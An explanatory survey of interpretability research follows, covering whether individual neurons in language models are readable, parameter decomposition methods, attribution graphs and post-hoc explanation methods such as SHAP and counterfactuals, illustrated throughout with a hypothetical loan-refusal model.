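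A small circuit is useful even if it leaves out most of what the model does. The 200 neurons account for the model's preference for "are" over "is", which is the kind of contrast a refused applicant asks about. But we may not know what the neurons in a small circuit represent. Arora and colleagues made more progress on this with questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

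Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features are copies of single neurons. They searched 13 transcoders for features with nearly the same input and output weights as one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. In early layers of the models they studied most closely, the share was near zero.

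They also report that only these neuron-like features reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start, but their own counts show that other features reappear too. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were neuron-like, compared with 10,500 of 22,000 in one with a million features. Learning features is therefore partly an indirect way of finding neurons, though large transcoders also repeatedly find other features.

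### Cammarata's 90%

Cammarata makes a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and would benefit if networks turned out to be readable.

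He now believes that he and others misread the classic examples. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he concluded that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also found that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly stored, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

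Cammarata argues that many neurons look polysemantic because they first detected one thing and later came to detect related things, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the same size and training data but updated the architecture with later techniques for helping deep layers learn, and 99–100% became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that the smallest networks had broader neurons rather than more confusing ones, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several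 for different kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together.

This is a good argument against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more concepts. The argument also depends on what the person judging considers easy to interpret.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on such judgements, since it changes with how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He counts these responses as offshoots of one job, but a stricter judge might count three jobs. He warns against treating the figure as precise.

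The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of readable neurons has risen. The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons in a much older model for which a short explanation accounted for most of the variation in activations. Cammarata's 90% figure is the share of neurons with one main function. A neuron could easily meet his criterion and fail the older one.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

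*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. All five researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and first asked how many of its neurons matter at once. For each word fragment, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, or prediction error, rose by only 2.9%, which would raise a perplexity of 6 to about 6.3.

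Pruning removes the same weights for every input, whereas here a neuron that is switched off for one word fragment may be among the strongest for the next. The result suggests that the model uses a small selection of neurons for each fragment, but it does not show that most neurons are dispensable.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

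The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways. A judge model that read only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. A model following the descriptions could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

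The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparison was with random text. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can easily tell a passage about Denver from one about cooking, without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The 73% figure is much better evidence because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word fragment, and the model has to be able to use the prediction.

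These results are mainly about a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the texts that activated each unit most, but noticeably harder when they included weaker activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons closely associated with one concept consistently respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different strengths, with little overlap. A description of a neuron may therefore need to include the range of activation strengths it applies to.

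### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these studies examine what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes once active. They used the fact that a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running list.

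One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although judged by its inputs alone it is a typical polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

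The figure is low partly because it is based on neurons' effects rather than on what activates them. A neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons has one effect, but someone who wants to know why it was active still has to look at the input. Similarly, a neuron that makes "refused" more likely might respond to high debts in one application and a spelling mistake in another, and the two applicants would need different explanations of the decision.

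Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the running list changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as methods that require training. These results make it less likely that the neurons' labels are merely plausible, but a neuron can be a good detector even if its label describes it incompletely.

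### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and calculated how many neurons each model had to keep for each word fragment. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means that they use all their neurons for every word fragment. The results for the dense families were:

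| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed, smallest to largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply.

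The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept all of its shared expert, which processes every word fragment. Including that expert raises the share of neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the word fragments. For example, an expert that receives mostly numbers will contain neurons that respond only to numbers. When inneratom-ai sorted the fragments with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This finding may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the fragment is.

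Individual neurons may still be readable, and inneratom-ai planned a separate study to test the 90% claim. But these results show that reading each neuron may not be enough to understand an output. A list of 286,000 neurons for one word fragment is far too long to serve as a reason, even if every entry has a clear label. A linear model with a million named features can have the same problem. A narrower question may need a much shorter list, such as the 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are".

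It is unclear how many predictions can be explained by so few neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly. They identified the most influential neurons for each of ten million prompts and grouped those that often occurred together. They counted a group as explaining part of a prediction if removing the group disrupted the prediction but removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

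Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as adding numbers and closing brackets. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained what at least one layer contributed for only 10.3% of new prompts, and what at least twelve layers contributed for only 3.3%. The researchers note that their search may have missed some groups, so these figures probably understate how often small groups are enough. Most of them also work at Goodfire. Their results are some of the strongest evidence against an optimistic reading of Cammarata's essay.

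### Other objections

Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as barely more than a guess and thinks it leaves the original difficulties as hard as before, according to the news article that reported the V-shape explanation. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, which is not so different. Potts commented before the studies by Tigges, Shone and Dunlap tested parts of the hypothesis.

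The article also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He and Cammarata could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because someone may know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the network computes those responses or combines them into an answer. Similarly, someone could know what every transistor in a chip does without understanding the program the chip is running. Hilton's figure is hard to assess without defining what it would mean to understand 1% of a model.

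*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on the texts used. One purpose of studying a model's internals is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, newly invented patterns, and prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. This request is sensible because a neuron described as responding to Colorado in ordinary text might do something else in a malicious prompt, which is when an auditor would most need the description to be right.

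Some concepts that learned features capture do not seem to have neurons of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Having more neurons seems to help, since the figure for neurons was 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them.

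Earlier work on image networks also favoured units other than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in its activations. The components explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compare neurons with learned dictionaries in experiments with people, and consider dictionaries a promising alternative. These results matter less for Cammarata's claim about modern architectures, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and he agrees that old image networks could have messy deep layers.

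### Readable neurons and unreadable weights

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and one of the model's neurons is strongly active when an applicant's debts are high. If switching off this neuron turns a refusal into an approval, the lender can say that the model refused the loan because it treated the debts as high, provided that the neuron's description is accurate for this application. The applicant can check this explanation by asking for a second assessment with a lower debt figure.

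Switching off one neuron may have no effect even when the description of that neuron is right. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers, that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by an average of 42 percentage points. The average change was only 8 points when they kept these six and four others that rank among the most influential neurons for more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers. This resembles the example of the forest fire with two arsonists, so the lender would have to name the whole group of neurons.

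Even if every neuron were readable, the individual weights would not be. Neurons in different layers of a language model communicate through the running list, so no single stored number connects one to the other. Ignoring the rescaling between blocks, the direct connection from neuron i to a weighted sum in neuron j is

Σ out_i(k) × in_j(k)

Here, out_i(k) is the weight with which neuron i writes to position k of the list, and in_j(k) is the weight with which neuron j reads from it. The sum has 4,096 terms in Llama-3.1-8B.

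Suppose the list has only three positions, the debt neuron's output weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and a later "high risk" neuron's input weights are 2, 1 and 4. The connection between them is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2. A person who knew what both neurons stood for could read this as "high debt increases the estimated risk". But the weight of 2 has no such meaning of its own, because it also multiplies what every other earlier neuron writes to position 1.

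The value of 2 is not fixed. Rotating the first two positions of the list by 45 degrees changes the debt neuron's first two output weights to about 0.49 and 0.21, and the risk neuron's first two input weights to about 0.71 and 2.12, but the connection is still 1.2. In models like Llama, after merging a few scaling factors into the weights, someone could rotate the whole list in this way and adjust the weights that read from it or write to it to match. Nearly all of those weights would change, but every neuron would have the same activation, and the applicant would get the same decision.

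## Tracing decisions to groups of parameters

Parameter decomposition is meant to separate the many uses of each weight in a network. It rewrites the weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights, each ideally serving one purpose, and then identifies which sets the network needed for a particular output. If this works, people can trace decisions to groups of parameters, though not to single ones.

### Splitting a weight matrix by hand

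Suppose a layer in the lender's network receives two numbers, which measure how far an applicant's debt is above or below average according to credit agencies A and B. The layer has two neurons. The first gives A's figure a weight of 3 and B's a weight of 1, and the second swaps these weights. The weight matrix is [3 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows. For an applicant whose debt is 2 above average according to both agencies, each neuron's weighted sum is 8.

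This matrix is the sum of two others:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

Each matrix on the right has rank one, so it calculates one weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result. The first matrix adds the two debt figures and sends twice the total to both neurons. The second subtracts B's figure from A's, then sends the difference to the first neuron and its negative to the second. In general, a rank-one matrix is a product uvᵀ, where v contains the input weights and u contains the fixed list of numbers. For the second matrix, both are (1, −1).

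When the agencies agree, their difference is zero and the second piece contributes nothing. The lender could remove all or half of it without changing this applicant's sums of 8. If the figures are 1 and −1, the total is zero, and the neurons' sums of 2 and −2 come entirely from the second piece. So the total and the difference each have their own piece, but the individual weights combine both pieces. The weight of 3, for instance, is 2 from the first piece plus 1 from the second.

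The pieces are also easy to edit. If the second piece wrote (0, 3) instead of (1, −1), the matrix would become [2 2; 5 −1]. All four weights would change, but the results would stay the same for applicants on whom the agencies agree. Rotating a language model's running list alters nearly all the weights that use it, but the pieces still calculate the same numbers because the directions they read from and write to rotate with the list.

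The same matrix can be split in other ways, such as one piece for each agency:

[3 1; 1 3] = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

The weights alone give no reason to prefer one split over the other, but the applicants' data can. If the agencies usually agree, the first split needs only one piece for most applicants, while the second needs two. If most applicants had a figure from only one agency and a zero for the other, the first split would need two pieces for most of them and the second only one.

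Current methods therefore look for pieces that meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
3. For that input, the others can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible. (Otherwise the whole network could count as one piece.)

The third requirement prevents pieces that cancel each other from passing as unneeded. Suppose someone adds two more pieces to the first split, [5 5; 5 5] and [−5 −5; −5 −5]. They cancel, so the total is still right, and removing both has no effect. But removing only the negative one would raise the agreeing applicant's sums from 8 to 28, so neither piece is unneeded.

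### From gradients to an adversary

Real matrices are too large to split by hand, so researchers train the pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was a complete set of weights for the network, so one component could cover a computation spread over several layers. The paper gives the example of a network that uses many neurons to store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing the component for that fact should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

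For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output. It kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked components and trained them so that together they reproduced that output. In three toy networks whose workings were known, it found the correct components with small errors.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identify three problems with this method. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and the method works only for a narrow range of choices. Gradients also often predict poorly what happens when a component is removed, as in the lender's review network, where a decisive weight could have a gradient of zero.

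Their stochastic version uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, which need much less memory. It also trains a second network to predict the importance of each piece for each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number m between g and 1:

W′ = Σ m(c) × u(c)v(c)ᵀ, with g(c) ≤ m(c) ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed. The network with weights W′ must still give the original output, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. The method therefore tests directly whether pieces can be removed, and it learns how many each input needs. However, it splits a computation spread over several matrices into several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

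This version solved toy problems that the earlier one could not. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then applied it to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. Two sentences are too few to learn much about what else those pieces do.

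Random removals are also a fairly weak test, because they rarely include the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the adversarial version, which searches for that combination. At each stage of training, an optimiser adjusts how much of each supposedly unneeded piece to remove, aiming to damage the output as much as possible, and training then adjusts the pieces to limit the damage. The method also penalises pieces that many inputs need, which makes one piece less likely to do two unrelated jobs.

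### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used this method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of these, in 24 matrices, leaving out the table that converts word fragments to and from lists of numbers. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these pieces for each word fragment.

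The pieces reproduce the original model almost perfectly when all are in place, but less well when only the needed ones remain. The perplexities below follow from the losses that Bushnaq and colleagues report. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model had been equally good:

| Version | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0 | 100% |
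| All pieces in place | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 20.5 | 8% |

The last two rows matter most for tracing, since an explanation would cite only the needed pieces. A perplexity of 18.9 is tolerable, but the comparison with training suggests that such explanations miss much of what the model learned late in training. Other methods have the same problem. When a single layer of GPT-4 was replaced with a sparse autoencoder, the model performed as if it had received only 10% of its training, although such percentages are hard to compare between models.

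Removals chosen by an adversary do more damage. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the divergence was 0.83, which roughly means that the damaged model gave less than half as much probability to the words the original would have chosen. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the two models' predictions had practically nothing in common. The decomposition therefore does not fully meet the third requirement.

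Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not be perfectly robust. A persistent adversary can add up tiny, random effects from thousands of pieces that play no real part in an output, so a perfectly robust decomposition might have to list them all. They suggest considering which removals people would make in practice instead. This is reasonable, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough, and they think their method should be able to achieve substantially more robustness than it does now.

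The pieces are fairly easy to interpret. In one test, an AI judge had to pick out the one text for which the model did not need a given piece from several for which it did. After the researchers excluded cases of very low importance, the pieces scored about as well as standard transcoder features. Many pieces also span more than one attention head. One pair in the second layer makes several heads attend to the preceding words, and removing the pair's interaction weakened this behaviour in all of them. Studying the heads separately would have shown only part of this mechanism in each.

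### "Her", "his" and a closing bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces needed for this prediction, again using an adversary to remove the others. They were left with 150 pieces and used gradients to estimate how strongly each influenced the next.

Two paths stood out. Along one, pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries information about her gender to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece on this path changed the model's first choice to "his". The other path detects the verb and makes pronouns more likely. This is a good contrastive explanation of why the model chose "her" rather than "his", and removing a piece from the original model confirmed part of it.

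When the search was repeated without an adversary, it selected only six pieces, which lay almost exactly on the same two paths. With only those six in place, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%, but it fell below 0.05% once an adversary could restore parts of the other pieces. The six pieces can produce "her", but the model also relies on many others to lower the probability of competing words. Even the set of 150 was incomplete, because an adversary could still reduce the probability of "her" to 44.3%.

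For "The prince lost", the search found 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the first set. A smaller search again found six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

The second case was "< u , v", after which the model closes the bracket with a probability of 54.7%. The search kept 158 pieces with an adversary and 14 without one. Removing one important piece reduced the probability to 15.8%, removing another reduced it to 24.3%, and removing both reduced it to 4.6%. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so these two pieces seem to determine which kind of bracket the model closes.

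Each case took detailed manual work, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 or 158 pieces. Even for one short word in a tiny model, the full list is too long to serve as a reason. The short version with two paths is readable but leaves out pieces that the prediction depends on.

They also rewrote one piece by hand. It responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and they changed its output so that the model would continue with "o" to make a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained small additions to the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method for adapting models. LoRA with ten examples did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general, while LoRA with 947 examples did better on both. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them,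 so the edit shows what is possible in a favourable case.

### Decomposing only what one needs

A lender that wants to explain loan refusals has little need to analyze the parts of a model used to write poetry. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what a model uses for chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They include ordinary text in training so that the pieces do not interfere with how the model processes such text.

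In the same four-layer model, they looked for the pieces that handle CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 such pieces, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but it had a divergence of at least 2 on every other language they tried.

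Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word table. Python programmers usually import the numpy library as "np" and pandas as "pd", and the model completes both lines correctly. They found 248 pieces for the two lines, picked two pairs, and swapped what the pieces in each pair write. The edited model imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed.

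The swap is better evidence than most removal experiments because training had rewarded the pieces only for surviving removals, not for working when rewired. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only this pair, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. They acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy target, and warn that if a model has two redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may find one and leave the other in the remainder.

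Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) address scale differently in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They tie each piece to a learned feature of the model's activations, so the piece is used exactly when the feature is active. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, whereas the adversarial method has to work backwards from the model's final output, which is harder in a deep model.

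Cao and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial one on one matrix in each of three models. In an odd-one-out test where guessing scores 20%, the pieces from their method scored 62% for Gemma-2-2B and 57% for Qwen3-8B. Those from the adversarial method scored 20% and 22%, about the same as guessing. This raises serious doubt about whether the adversarial method can be scaled up, but Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, and it has so many settings that it might do better with more tuning.

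Cao and colleagues' method does not require the pieces to add up to the original matrix or to be removable in any combination, because these conditions had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The pieces are therefore less securely tied to the original weights. Still, subtracting selected pieces from the Qwen3-8B matrix was 6.7 times as selective for the intended features as subtracting random ones. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found pieces that match known steps in its name-completion circuit. They note that transcoders are a special case of their framework.

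### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers had traced outputs of a much larger model in 2025, without decomposing its parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of learned features that imitates all the model's blocks of neurons. Each feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later block.
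2. Put these features in place of the neurons to create a substitute model.
3. For the prompt in question, add whatever the features failed to reproduce as error terms, and fix the attention heads' choices of which words to draw on at their original values. The substitute now gives exactly the original output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, which is its activation times the connection between them. These effects simply add up, because the nonlinear steps between features are gone or frozen.
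5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

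The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". Changing which US state is represented inside the model changes the capital in its output, so "Austin, because Dallas is in Texas" is more than a sensible justification. A refused applicant wants this kind of reason, but it refers to learned features and not to any parameter.

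Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic later released tools for making such graphs of models with public weights. It wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

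### An explanation of the substitute

A more basic objection is that an attribution graph explains the substitute, which could reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Adding error terms makes their outputs match for one prompt, but their mechanisms can still differ. Without error terms, the substitute for an 18-layer model agreed with the original's most likely next word for only half of a set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also altered activations in both the original and the substitute with error terms. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

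In one example, a version that imitated each layer separately had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that seemed to strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, so if the exchange takes place in the original model, the graph leaves it out. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the graph can also include information that moved from one word to another without explaining why the model moved it.

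Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition avoids this problem, since any combination of its pieces is a possible set of weights for the original network. A transcoder has a different structure and can have far more capacity, so it may compute things in ways the original cannot. One symptom is that larger transcoders split general features into ever narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to their method from half to four times the usual number, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time.

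This advantage does not make every explanation based on the pieces accurate. The paths for "her" also come from an attribution graph, which estimates influences with gradients and cannot itself calculate the output. For both methods, the best-supported claims are the ones researchers checked by changing the original model. The Dallas explanation passed such a check, so the evidence for its main step does not depend on the substitute being accurate in other respects.

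The methods have also been applied to models of very different sizes. A model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that decomposing the largest models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known correct answers to guide the engineering. Attribution graphs already work for some prompts on a commercial model, but they are less closely tied to the parameters. So far, nobody has combined that scale with the stricter tests used in parameter decomposition.

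### Discovered or imposed?

A method that searches for a small number of simple pieces will return some even if the network has no natural parts. Braun and colleagues introduce the problem with the qualifier "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues call the existence of such mechanisms in real networks a philosophical assumption. They also describe their measures of simplicity as proxies and say they have no reason to think these are the best ones.

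Vigouroux and Sharkey report that full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starts matched only moderately. Repeated runs should find the same pieces if those pieces are already in the model. The average similarity between a piece and its closest counterpart was about 0.5, where 1 means that they read from or write to the same direction and 0 means the directions are unrelated. Their targeted decompositions agreed much better.

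Some of this disagreement between runs may be harmless. If a model always uses two pieces of a matrix together, the method can divide them up differently without changing the output, so two runs may find the same pair in different forms. But this may not explain every mismatch. It would help to compare groups of pieces across runs and check whether they predict the same effects of editing the model.

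There is better evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the network. The methods recover the right answers in toy models, and the number of pieces in use stays nearly constant when more are available. The numpy and pandas swap is the most persuasive evidence, because an arbitrary division of the weights would be unlikely to predict the result of rewiring them.

The two-by-two matrix suggests that the choice between "discovered" and "imposed" is too simple. Both ways of splitting the matrix are accurate, and each correctly predicts the effect of removing one of its own pieces. Which one gives shorter explanations depends on the weights and on whether the agencies usually agree about the applicants. Similarly, a decomposition of a language model depends on the text that researchers use to find it. An auditor who wants to know how the model handles unusual or malicious prompts would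 therefore have to include such prompts in the search, or at least test the pieces on them afterwards.

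## Explaining from outside, or building a readable model

Analyzing a network's internal parts requires access to its weights and a lot of computation, and the resulting list of parts is often too long to read. Many lenders and researchers instead use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the decision. Such an explanation can be simple but wrong, so its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed, matters a lot. Others argue that important decisions should come from models that people can read.

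### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender's network adds a debt part and an income part to get a refusal score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.55. The debt part, which comes from the ten-parameter network described earlier, is 0 for debts of up to 20% of income, rises to 0.2 at 40% and 0.8 at 60%, and stays at 0.8 above that. The income part is 0.01 for every thousand that income is below 60,000. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 70% of income scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.

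A saliency map shows which pixels of an image a classification is most sensitive to. The simplest kind is made by running backpropagation back to the input and colouring each pixel according to its gradient. For the loan, the gradient is −0.01 per thousand for income and 0 for debt, because the score is flat above 60%.

LIME fits a small linear model around a single case:

1. Create artificial applicants by altering the real applicant's features.
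2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Give more weight to those who are most like the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model to the network's scores and report its coefficients.

The result depends on how much the artificial applicants differ. If their debts range from 65% to 75%, the debt coefficient is 0. If their debts are 50%, 70% and 90%, weighted equally, the debt parts are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, and the best-fitting line has a debt coefficient of 0.0075 per percentage point.

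SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline among the features. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 40%, who scores 0.3. Moving from the baseline to the real applicant raises the debt part of the score by 0.6 and the income part by 0.1, whichever feature changes first, so the Shapley values are 0.6 for debt and 0.1 for income. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many baseline applicants.

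A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. With debts of 45%, the applicant would have scored 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 and received the loan. Changing income alone would not have been enough, since the applicant's actual debts already add 0.8 to the score.

| Method | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (gradient) | 0 | −0.01 per thousand |
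| LIME with widely spread applicants | +0.0075 per percentage point | −0.01 per thousand |
| SHAP | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Counterfactual | Reduce to 45% | No income is enough |

Every entry is correct, but some could lead to bad advice. A loan officer who saw only the gradients might tell the applicant to earn more, which could never work. One who saw only the SHAP values might suggest paying off a little debt, but the score does not change until debts fall below 60%. The counterfactual answers the applicant's question directly, and the lender can check it by running the network once more.

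The smallest change can be hard to identify. An applicant with the same income and debts of 50% scores 0.7, and could have got the loan by cutting debts to 45% or by earning 55,000. Browne and Swift describe how Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in response to European data protection law, compare such changes by dividing each one by how far that feature typically lies from its median. If that distance is 10 percentage points for debt and 15,000 for income, the debt change counts as 0.5 and the income change as 1, so the lender would report the debt change. An applicant who expects a pay rise might have preferred to hear about the income change.

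### What an attribution cannot predict

SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients, are popular because they are complete and linear. Completeness means that the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function.

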